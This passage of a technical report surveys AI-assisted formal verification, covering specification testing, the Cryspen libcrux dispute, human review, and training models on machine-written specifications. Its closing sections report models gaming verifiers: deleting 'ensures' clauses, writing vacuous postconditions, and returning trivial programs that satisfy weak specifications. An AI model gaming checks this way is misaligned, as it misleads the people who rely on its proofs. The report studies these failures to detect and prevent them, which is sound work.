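Once a team has code that verifies, it can also use *mutation*, which means making a small change and checking whether verification still succeeds. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that changes the program but not the specification. In the binary search, one such change replaces `a[lo] == k` with `false`, so that the program always returns -1. If the specification has only the range bound, Dafny still accepts the program, which shows that the specification is too weak.

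A changed program can also pass because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For example, replacing `return lo` with `return hi` gives the same result because the two are equal when the loop ends. A person has to tell such cases from real weaknesses in the specification, which is the most laborious part of the method.

Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 changed programs from 794 Dafny files, mostly from DafnyBench. On average, the verifier rejected 82% of the changed versions of a file. They picked 24 files at random and spent eight hours reading the 284 changes that the verifier had accepted in methods with a postcondition. Of these, 157 made no difference, 77 pointed to a weak specification, and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from only five specifications. One, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to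 contain the new value. Another was the shared-numbers specification above, which also let through a program that always returned an empty list.

The 82% overstates how strong the specifications are, because a change to the code can also fail verification by breaking a loop invariant. In the binary search, the invariants force the program to find the leftmost match even if the specification allows any match. Most small changes to that program break an invariant, make the program return something that isn't a match, or have no effect. Testing such changes would therefore probably not reveal that the specification allows any match.

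*IronSpec* (Amaral et al., 2024), a framework for testing specifications, includes a technique that would find the missing clause. It strengthens the specification and checks whether the method still verifies. If someone adds the clause to "any match", Dafny accepts the binary search unchanged, so the program guarantees more than the specification requires. That may be intentional, and somebody has to decide whether the user needs the extra guarantee. The technique found two faults in 14 Dafny methods. Together with simple automatic checks and hand-written test proofs, it helped *IronSpec* find ten specification bugs across six real verified systems.

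### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted reference specification exists, a verifier can compare a generated one with it on all inputs, not just examples. The comparison should treat preconditions and postconditions separately, because a specification can be too strong in one and too weak in the other. *Spec-Harness* (2026) illustrates this with the Java method that swaps upper and lower case. The postcondition is too weak, as the previous section described, and has to be strengthened. The precondition has to be relaxed, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method should return unchanged.

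VerusEval checks four implications. P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference.

| Implication | What a real failure means | Example for the leftmost search |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | excludes an input it should cover (weak) | requires an array without repeats |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | accepts a wrong output (weak) | accepts any match |
| P ⇒ P₀ | covers inputs outside the task (over-strong) | doesn't require a sorted array |
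| Q₀ ⇒ Q | rejects a correct output (over-strong) | numbers positions from one |

If the verifier proves all four implications, the two specifications are equivalent. *VeriContest* also checks that preconditions are equivalent by proving the two implications between them, with a model writing the proofs. It tests postconditions by running them, because their equivalence is much harder to prove.

Wang and colleagues applied VerusEval to 13,716 generated files for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the required function. Only 42.3% of these passed the triviality check, the tests and the comparison with the reference. At least one check flagged another 53.5%, and the rest had checks that didn't finish. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Of the files that passed every available test, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to their references.

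The 53.5% figure probably overestimates the share of faulty specifications, because many files were flagged only because a proof failed. Of the flagged files, 44.7% (about 24% of all accepted files) had a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality. For most of the others, nobody knows whether the two specifications differ.

VerusEval also compares postconditions more strictly than necessary, because it checks them on all inputs, even those that both preconditions exclude. Suppose a specification for the leftmost search says that the element just before the match is smaller than k, instead of saying that no earlier element equals k. The two conditions are equivalent on sorted arrays. But on the unsorted array [20, 10, 20] with k = 20, result 2 satisfies only the first, so a faithful specification would fail the comparison. The researchers accepted this because a failure can then be traced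 to a single clause.

Of the 3,765 flagged files, 84.1% failed at least one of the last two implications, which check whether the specification is stricter than its reference, and 57.5% failed at least one of the first two. A stricter specification may still be right, since the code that comes with it meets the extra requirement and the reference may have left out something the user needs. But if the extra requirement isn't part of the task, the specification will reject other correct programs.

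The models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two from DeepSeek, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The differences between the checks should change less with newer models, since they depend on what each check can detect.

Two carefully written specifications can be equivalent even when a model fails to prove it. In COINS, 29 exercises had both a human-written and a model-written specification that passed all the stages. Gemini proved only 9 of these pairs equivalent. It proved one direction for 3 others, which the researchers inspected by hand and found to be equivalent. *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses this by pairing its equivalence proof with a second procedure that tries to certify that a specification is weak. A specification that gets neither proof remains undecided, which is more accurate than counting it as a failure.

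### When the reference is wrong

A comparison with a reference is only as good as the reference. Wang and colleagues looked for suspicious ones among their 762, mainly by searching for trivial clauses and for cases where several models had written the same stricter specification. This selected 61 references. After two independent judgments and an expert's review, they labeled 36 as candidate defects:

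- 20 left out a guarantee.
- 7 stated a condition incorrectly, such as a range of values.
- 6 were trivial.
- 3 involved a property that a Verus specification can't express.

The reference specification for finding the smallest element of an array didn't require the result to be an element of the array. A comment in the file suggests that the requirement was lost when somebody translated the task from Dafny. All 11 accepted specifications for this task, from five models, included the requirement, and the comparison had flagged all of them. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to it.

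The researchers deliberately picked suspicious references, so 36 out of 61 isn't an error rate for the benchmark. At least 4.7% of all 762 references are candidate defects, and nobody reviewed the rest. The reviewers compared the references with the programs, not with the original task descriptions, so they could have missed cases where the reference and the program were both wrong. The audit of CLEVER, which compared references with descriptions, found a much larger share faulty.

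Wrong references also affect the tests. In VerusEval, the reference specification determines which outputs count as wrong, and the reference program supplies the correct ones. If the reference leaves out a requirement, outputs that break it never enter the test suite, so agreement between the tests and the comparison is not independent confirmation. Agreement among models is a good reason to recheck a reference, but models can share a misreading, so whether to change it should depend on what the task requires.

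### A recommended order

Most teams don't have a reference specification. They can start with the checks that need the least preparation and fix the problems each check reveals before running the next.

1. Search the files for methods without an `ensures` clause and for unproved assumptions. If specifications are in separate files, a check like Vempaty and colleagues' can also find methods that never use them.
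2. Find a realistic input that satisfies the precondition, then try to prove that the postcondition is always true.
3. Write examples from the description before reading the specification. Include repeated values, empty inputs and answers at either end. If several answers are acceptable, include more than one of them. Add wrong outputs and invalid inputs that each break a single requirement. Run the specification on these examples, or use symbolic testing if it can't run.
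4. Generate more wrong outputs with both mechanical changes and faults written by a model, and check a sample of them against the description.
5. Once the code verifies, strengthen the specification to see what else the code guarantees. Then change the code and read the changes that survive.
6. Have a different model write a second specification from the description alone, and try to prove that the two are equivalent. Clover's consistency checks automate a version of this. If a proof fails, look for an input on which the specifications disagree, and go back to the description to decide which one is right.

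The first three steps would expose all six faulty specifications of the leftmost search, provided the examples include a repeated number and a match at position 0. The later steps take more time, mostly for reading survivors and disagreements. They are easier to justify when many other programs rely on the code or a wrong result would have serious consequences.

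## What a person still has to review

The checks in the previous section can show that a specification is weak, but a person still has to decide which outputs are right. A proof also depends on the formal model matching the program people run, and on the compiler, libraries and hardware behaving as the proof assumes, neither of which a verifier can confirm.

### What a proof takes for granted

A person still has to choose which properties to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. The important property might be that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one thread can't hold up the others. Someone also has to decide whether the program can run out of memory. A proof of one property may establish nothing about the others.

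A second example is the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). A model translating this into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the precondition is never true and the Lean version of the claim is provable. A reviewer who compared only the equations would miss the error, because the model copied them correctly.

*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't easily solve the problem.

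Whether the model matches the code is a more technical question. Dafny and Verus check the source code that programmers compile, but with Rocq or Lean, somebody usually has to translate an existing program into a model first. If an AI model does this by reading the code, it may drop an error path, and the proof then covers a program without that path. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator, because correcting one of its rules corrects every program translated with it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies such tools to production cryptographic code. Anyone relying on the proof must also trust the translator, unless somebody has verified it.

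In November 2026, Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal without translating its source code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proofs are about the compiled program for Arm processors, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Users must still trust a formal description of the processor and of Linux. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations satisfy their contracts.

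### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, develops the Rust library libcrux, which includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are standard methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, respectively, and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) described how they proved that the ML-KEM code is functionally correct and never panics (stops with a runtime error). They used the tool hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language with its own verifier.

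In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that Cryspen's ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same seed on two Arm computers. The cause was unverified fallback code for processors that lack certain instructions. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) described five more faults in Cryspen's libraries, all in unverified code. In one, a message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse values that must never repeat, which could let an attacker read messages. In another, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but an unverified wrapper turned the error into a crash.

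Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that the proofs cover only the verified modules and that the rest needs ordinary testing and review. Bhargavan cited HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C support code, only 1,800 lines long. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

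Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with two wrong definitions in the ML-KEM specification and one false lemma. The simplest of the three concerns decompression. To save space, ML-KEM stores numbers from 0 to 3,328 in d bits. It expands a stored value y by rounding 3329y/2^d to the nearest whole number, which a program can do by adding half the divisor and rounding down:

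$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d-1), although the Rust code used the right formula. 1,664 is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had apparently copied it from the definition above. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input, but for d = 11 they agree on more than two thirds of them.

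The other wrong definition left out the encryption step that converts a polynomial back from the form used for fast multiplication. Again, the Rust code and the English comment above it were right. The false lemma stated that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit.

F* didn't report these errors because it never checked the relevant proofs. Cryspen's build *admitted* several modules by default, meaning it accepted their proofs unchecked, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the slow ones. But Cryspen's status page listed the affected modules as verified for correctness. Bhargavan also replied that all the code had to be reverified for every change to the repository.

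A few days later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported a wrong specification of multiplication on Intel processors. Proofs in the ML-DSA code used it as an axiom. Like `assume(false)` in Verus, a false axiom can make anything provable, so those proofs do not establish that the code is correct.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. By that count, nobody found code covered by a completed proof that gave a wrong result when run, which supports a narrow reading of Bhargavan's claim. But completed proofs covered less of the code than Cryspen claimed in its documentation, and a customer reading the status page had no way to know that.

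Running all the proofs would probably have exposed the two wrong ML-KEM definitions, because F* can't prove that correct code matches a wrong formula. A team loses this protection if a model writes the code from the specification, since the model can implement the wrong formula and prove that the code matches it.

Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and then merging them under a Cryspen employee's name. Cryspen has since made some concessions. The advisory reproduced in Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter fault. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post hostile to Cryspen, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

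The dispute gives little reason to reject verification itself. Apple verified its own ML-DSA code and found a missing step that could, in rare cases, produce wrong output. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), conventional testing would probably have missed it. Apple still combines proofs with conventional testing and independent review.

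### What to read, and in what order

A reviewer can start with the questions that are cheapest to answer.

1. Find out which code has a proof and whether the verifier checked it. The log of a full build is better evidence than a status page. Review and test all the other code as usual, since that is where most of the Cryspen bugs were.
2. Read the assumptions, including axioms, contracts for outside libraries and descriptions of hardware. For each one, ask who tested it and how.
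3. Read the main theorem, starting with its precondition, and then every definition it uses.
4. Go through the requirements one at a time and find the clause that covers each. Someone who reads only the specification can easily miss what it leaves out. Include requirements about speed and security, which a specification of inputs and outputs doesn't cover.
5. Run the definitions on published examples. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a Lean specification that follows the official standard's layout, so people can compare them line by line, and that also runs on known test cases. A single test, decompressing 0 with d = 1, would have exposed Cryspen's wrong constant.
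6. Put an old bug back and see whether the proof fails. DeepMind did this with two bugs that Signal had already fixed, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved both faulty versions insecure.
7. If the proof is about a translation, find out what produced it and from which version of the code. Unless a trusted mechanical translator did, use differential testing to compare the two programs.

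An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem's precondition deserves attention because it limits the guarantee to data smaller than 1 GiB, so a user with larger files has none. The agent chose that limit because it made the proof easier. The theorem also covers only the new compressor used with the new decompressor, so evidence that other programs can read the files has to come from tests. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.

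Compilation can also break a security requirement after the proof is finished. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because differences in timing can reveal the key. Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes turn code written this way into code whose timing varies, and Cryspen doesn't prove that its compiled programs are free of this problem.

The reviewer can skip the proofs and hints, however long they are, once a trusted checker has accepted them. Reviewing the theorems before anyone proves them also helps. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents first write a theorem for every Rust function and leave the proofs blank. The laborious proof work begins only after people and independent agents have reviewed the main theorems. From then on, agents need human approval to change a specification, an axiom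 or the code.

### How much there is to read

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, so that people can review a specification instead of generated code. Kleppmann accepts that reading specifications takes expertise, but argues that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, for example, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

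Those figures explain why verification used to take so much effort, but they don't show how much a reviewer has to read. The useful ratio for that is specification to code, but published line counts often don't separate specifications from proofs. For example, the 245,000 lines of F* in HACL* include both source code and proofs.

For small functions, the specification can be longer than the code. The leftmost search at the start of this report has 10 lines of specification and 6 of code, not counting headers and braces. Larger systems can also need long specifications, as the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench do. Signal has one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but its 26,000 trusted lines would fill about 500 printed pages. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor and Linux, so reviewers of the next program should have less new material to read.

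Descriptions in English can be much shorter than code. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had a model write specifications for 72 code changes that developers at a company had made with AI assistants. The specifications were on average 5.6 times shorter than the changes, counted in characters. To test them, a second agent rebuilt each change from its specification alone. The rebuilt changes averaged 5.06 out of 6 on a scale that combines tests with model judgments.

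One change to a tool that deletes leftover records was over 100,000 characters long. Its specification listed 34 requirements in under 10,000 characters. The developer's own summary was clear and accurate, but the program rebuilt from it scored 0.5, while the one rebuilt from the specification scored 6. Among other omissions, the summary didn't distinguish between failing to read a record and failing to delete it. A reviewer could approve such a summary without noticing what it leaves out.

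These specifications come partly from the finished code, so they may list its bugs as requirements. Paltenghi and Chandra haven't yet tested whether the specifications help human reviewers.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a specification is easier to write than an optimized program. If the rule is hard to state, a simple reference program can serve as the specification, as in the equivalence proofs described earlier. This works well when the hard part is making the program fast, but much less well when it is deciding the rules, as in a billing system.

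Sceptics reply that writing a complete specification is a large project. *The Specification Spectrum* uses the term "specification inversion" for having to write a flawless, comprehensive specification before proving that a system is fully correct. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 took years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered. As Galois argues, a system's owners often haven't agreed on what it should do, so a reviewer has nothing definite to compare the specification with. De Moura accepts part of this. For a voting system or a medical device, someone has to decide what "correct" means, and a formal specification only makes that decision visible.

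There seems to be no controlled study of how well people find faults in formal specifications. The indirect evidence is mixed. Expert reviewers missed weak specifications in both dafny-synthesis and *VeriContest*. Cryspen's wrong definitions for ML-KEM survived for 18 months, even though ML-KEM has a published standard, which should make review unusually easy. But Symbolic Software found them by reading the files carefully, within a week of publishing its first findings. Reading can therefore work when someone compares each definition with a clear standard and is looking for mistakes.

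People may be better at judging examples. Lahiri describes a study of TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, the tool might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, repeated elements count once. In the study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The study was small, used benchmark problems and didn't ask anyone to read a formal specification, but the improvement is large.

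Lahiri's research programme, intent formalization, builds on this idea. A team starts with tests for the most ambiguous parts of a request and adds fuller specifications only where reliability justifies the effort. A good invariant for a whole data structure can also replace hundreds of single-function specifications, leaving much less to review. The open problems Lahiri lists include moving beyond benchmark problems, handling changes to existing code, and finding the best way to involve the user.

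The optimists' case is strongest for cryptography, compression and other software with a published standard or a simple reference program. A reviewer can compare the specification with that standard or program, which is fairly stable, and test both on known examples. For a new business application, users' time is probably better spent on questions like TiCoder's than on a complete formal specification, because users can say what should happen in a particular case even if they can't read the logic. The resulting tests leave most inputs unchecked, so the team shouldn't describe the application as verified.

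## Training models on specifications that models wrote

A person can review the specification of one important program, but training a model takes thousands of specifications, and nobody will read most of them. Verified code is attractive for training because a verifier can grade any number of attempts without human help, but it can grade them only against a specification that somebody has supplied. A developer can generate millions of attempts from DafnyBench and still have specifications for only 782 programs.

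More attempts at the same exercises also stop helping. In a popular form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a model attempts an exercise several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the comparison teaches nothing. For an exercise that the model solves with probability p, Tan gives the chance that K attempts include both a success and a failure:

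$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If a model has probability p of solving an exercise on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is over 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. A model therefore uses up a fixed set of exercises as it improves, and needs new ones that it can solve some of the time. People write too few specifications to supply these exercises, so researchers have models write specifications.

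### Making verified programs in bulk

Most of the resulting datasets teach proof writing, usually by having a model restore deleted hints, as in DafnyBench.

A post on the Dafny blog describes an early version of this approach, used for a tool called dafny-annotator. The tool prompts a model for five candidate hints, tries each one at every possible place in a method, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats this up to five times. To get more training programs, its developers had GPT-4o propose ideas, implement them, add hints and extend the results. For $10 they got 699 programs that compiled, though only 46 verified completely. They extracted 1,107 hints that Dafny had accepted.

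Training on human-written programs from DafnyBench raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 15.7% to 20.5% on 83 held-out programs. Adding synthetic programs with specifications written by GPT-4o raised it to 50.6%. But Code Llama 7B scored 39.8% with or without the synthetic programs, so the benefit isn't dependable. The synthetic programs were filtered only by whether Dafny verified them.

Poesia and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, built the much larger Formal Disco for Dafny, Verus and Frama-C (a tool for verifying C programs). It divides the work among three kinds of model-based worker:

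- An *initiator* reads the README file of a random GitHub project and up to two snippets of the language's documentation, then writes a small program loosely inspired by them, with a specification.
- A *fixer* reads the verifier's errors and tries to repair the program, up to three times.
- An *extender* adds something to a program that already verifies, such as a new method or lemma.

Without the README files, Claude Opus 4.5 kept returning to textbook subjects such as stacks and search trees, and the share of its attempts that led to a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%. After some initial runs with Claude models, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was trained on the successful attempts and took over. In each round, it was trained on the one-third of successes that added most to the dataset's variety, as measured by features such as loop structure and method length.

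After Qwen was trained on hint restoration, its first-attempt success rate on VerusBench rose from 8.7% to 43.0%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. Its rate for proving lemmas from DafnyBench rose from 4.5% to 25.5%, still far below Opus's 61.6%.

*AlphaVerus* (2024) uses a model to translate existing Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. The model proposes translations, using earlier successes as examples, and the system uses tree search to look for repairs to those that fail. A group of models then reviews the translations that verify and discards those with flawed specifications. This step is needed because a translation that drops a clause from the specification may verify more easily than a faithful one. The remaining translations serve as examples in the next round, so the system can gradually translate harder programs. But it can't produce more programs than the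 247 it started with.

VeruSyn, the system in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), avoids that limit by having a model invent the programs as well. It works in four steps:

1. Train Llama 3.3 70B on about 10,000 small verified programs that Chen and colleagues had produced, together with examples of debugging.
2. Give the model the opening of a training prompt, without the program that would normally follow, and let it continue. It writes a Rust program with a specification and then a version with a proof. Stop when 95% of the latest 500 programs duplicate earlier ones. This is *self-synthesis*.
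3. Have Verus experts write close to 1,000 short programs, each showing one feature from the Verus tutorial, and have the model write thousands of variations on each. This is *tutorial-based synthesis*.
4. Remove duplicates, run Verus, let the model try to repair the failures, and train a new model on the successes. Then go through steps 2 to 4 again.

Two rounds produced 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after deduplication. Verus accepted 7.7 million of those, and 6.9 million still verified under a newer release.

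VeruSyn also rejects an answer if the model cheated by changing the specification, adding an unproved assumption or writing a loop that never ends. In one rejected proof, the model had deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into preconditions. Without such checks, the model would learn to cheat more and more. But the checks only compare the finished program with the specification the model started from, so a specification that was weak from the beginning passes.

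Formal Disco has a similar gap. A fixer succeeds if the program compiles and verifies, so deleting an `ensures` clause can count as a repair. Formal Disco's measures of variety don't show whether a specification rejects wrong outputs. DafnyBench's human-written programs are also still more varied than Formal Disco's in the form of their specifications and hints.

Weak specifications do limited damage here because the model is learning to write proofs for specifications it is given, and a weak specification still makes a valid, if easier, exercise. Poesia and colleagues also drop programs that verify without any hints, which should remove many of the trivial ones. Using the datasets to teach a model to write specifications would be much riskier, since the model could learn to omit the same requirements that the weak specifications omit.

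### Do better proofs carry over to real systems?

VeruSyn's evaluation shows that success on small programs poorly predicts success on real systems. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B trained on different data, each given 100 attempts per task without repairs. The last column covers 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, all from systems that supplied no training data.

| Training data | Small programs (VerusBench) | Real systems (VeruSAGE-Bench) |
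|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3% | 10% |
| Chen and colleagues' programs | 65% | 6% |
| *AlphaVerus* programs | 22% | 11% |
| VeruSyn's 6.9 million programs | 79% | 15% |
| 4,557 records of an agent at work | 47% | 35% |
| VeruSyn's programs and the agent records | 75% | 39% |

Training on Chen and colleagues' programs helped the model a lot on small tasks but made it slightly worse on real systems. Even 6.9 million synthetic programs added only 5 points on real systems, while a few thousand records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing proofs, including its reasoning and verifier runs, added 25. About 30% of those records came from three real systems with human-written specifications, and the rest came from VeruSyn's own programs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the recorded reasoning from that of the realistic specifications, so either or both may explain the gain.

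The main practical benefit is lower cost. With several rounds of repair, the small trained model solved 49% of the real-system tasks at $0.61 each, compared with 54% at $39.24 for Sonnet 4.5 under the same conditions. Stronger models working as coding agents have since done far better, as described earlier, but they cost more. Training on the synthetic programs took about 48 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, so it is worthwhile only for someone with a lot of proofs to write.

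### Teaching a model to write specifications

Ye and colleagues made training data for writing specifications. They ran VeriSpecGen, their system for testing and repairing specifications requirement by requirement, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12,901 programming-contest problems. They could translate 11,981 of the problems into Lean, and 6,842 runs ended with a specification that passed every test.

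This filter removes weak specifications much better than a verifier does, because VeriSpecGen's tests include wrong outputs. The correct outputs came from the contests' own tests, so they didn't depend on how the model interpreted the description. The drawback is that 43% of the translated problems yielded no specification, and the ones that did are probably easier to specify than average.

Each run also left a record of its intermediate steps, such as splitting a description into requirements or repairing one clause. Ye and colleagues turned these records into 343,827 training examples. They then compared three versions of the data on the specification tasks in *VERINA*, scoring each model's first attempt:

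| Training data | Examples | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| Final specifications only | 6,842 | 9.5% | 30.4% |
| All steps except test writing | 121,531 | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| All steps | 343,827 | 22.8% | 43.5% |

Training on the final specifications alone barely helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Ye and colleagues conclude that models need to see how a specification comes about. This is plausible, but the versions of the data with intermediate steps are also about 18 and 50 times as large, so quantity could also explain the difference. Training also lowered the 4B model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 40%.

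### What happens when acceptance is the reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, not finished examples to imitate. The obvious reward for a specification is whether the verifier accepts it together with the code, but this favors weak specifications.

In a hypothetical example, a model can write either weak specifications, which verify 95% of the time, or strong ones, which verify 40% of the time because they need harder proofs. The weak ones reject 20% of a set of wrong outputs, and the strong ones reject all of them.

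| Specification | Average reward for acceptance | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

If acceptance is the whole reward, training pushes the model towards weak specifications. Multiplying the reward by the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects favours strong specifications instead, but only if the wrong outputs are well chosen. If they were so crude that weak specifications rejected half of them, weak specifications would earn 0.475, more than the 0.40 that strong ones earn. In this example, weak specifications earn more whenever they reject over about 42% of the wrong outputs (0.40/0.95).

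*Re:Form* (2025), by the Veri-Code team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, measured the effect in practice. The team trained models to add specifications and hints to existing Dafny code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written reference specifications for 20,000 programs, most translated from Python. The models learned Dafny's syntax by imitating 3,000 of these and then practiced on 4,500 others.

One version of the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. Another added a bonus if the specification was at least as strong as the reference, which the model didn't see. Dafny checked this with two implications like those in VerusEval. The specification had to cover every input that the reference covers and, for those inputs, reject every output that the reference rejects.

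These are the results for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on held-out programs:

| Training | Accepted by Dafny | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for acceptance and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance alone raised the acceptance rate by 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. A model with half a billion parameters reached almost the same acceptance rate, 92.8%, but only 20.7% of its specifications were as strong as the reference. Some postconditions, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"`, had nothing to do with the program.

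One program searches a square grid for a cell marked "p" and returns its position, or (-1, -1) if there is none. After training for acceptance, the model wrote a specification requiring only that each coordinate be at least -1 and less than the size of the grid. After training for strength, its specification covered both outcomes, including a missing "p", which the reference specification had excluded with a precondition. *Re:Form* presents this version as stronger than the reference. As printed, however, the model's version accepts (-1, 5) for any grid because neither of its clauses applies when only one coordinate is -1, whereas the reference rules out that answer.

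*SpecRL* needs no reference specification. It rewards accepted specifications with the rejection score described earlier, and creates the wrong outputs by altering the program's own outputs. For example, for a method that returns the largest element of an array, or -1 if the array is empty, the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array.

A specification earns a reward of 0.25 if it covers only nonempty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element, because it rejects only the 3. Also requiring the result to be one of the elements raises the reward to 0.75. To earn the full reward, the specification must also define the result for an empty array. On programs with several interacting functions, a 7B model trained this way had a verification rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained by imitation. Its score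 for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher.

*Re:Form* and *SpecRL* both start from the code and require the specification to match it. If the code mistakenly charges a fee on a $50 order, as in the earlier shipping example, a specification that describes the mistake can earn the full reward. Training on these rewards therefore doesn't teach a model to find out what the user wanted.

### When the fixed specification is weak

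A simple way to stop a model from weakening its specification is to supply the specification and let the model write only the code. Tan tried this with Qwen2.5 7B on 618 Dafny tasks that models had translated from APPS. The model received a reward of 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or switched off verification.

The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that many of the programs had shrunk to a line or two. In a task about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Tan examined only five held-out tasks at each stage of training, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from weak specifications.

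Tan then moved from the APPS tasks to the whole vericoding benchmark. The model-based filter described earlier had kept 1,149 of its Dafny tasks, and Tan trained on 919 of these. The average reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of the run. The filter had removed easy sources of reward, and the remaining tasks were often too hard for any of the eight attempts to succeed.

In a final experiment, the model had up to four attempts and received Dafny's error messages between attempts. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t-1), so earlier successes earned more. After training, the model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks.

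Tan's summary compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but the final experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3 30B, and allowed more attempts. The 9.7% also includes credit for programs that only compiled, so a model whose programs all compiled but never verified would have scored 10%. A more informative comparison is with the larger model before training, when it verified 5.4%. Training helped considerably, but it didn't teach the model to repair its mistakes. Of 90 held-out successes in the logs, 87 came on the first attempt.

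### One model proposes, another solves

Self-play could in principle supply new specifications without end. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, applied it to Verus, starting from 274 specifications translated from Dafny:

1. A solver model attempts each specification several times, and Verus checks the results.
2. The share of successes determines whether the specification counts as easy, medium, hard or impossible.
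3. A proposer model sees some of these specifications with their labels and writes new ones at a requested level of difficulty.
4. The solver trains on programs that verified, with at most one per specification, and the process repeats.

The solver was a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. After self-play, it solved 25.3% of a set of MBPP problems and 16.2% of a set of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. With the same training but without the newly proposed specifications, it solved 11.0% of each set. The main experiment took about a day on eight GPUs.

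The researchers removed duplicates and checked that each proposed specification was well formed, using a form of Verus that ignores the code. This check doesn't test how strong the specification is. The sorting function that Wilf and colleagues use as an illustration has a postcondition requiring the output to be sorted. If it requires nothing more, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

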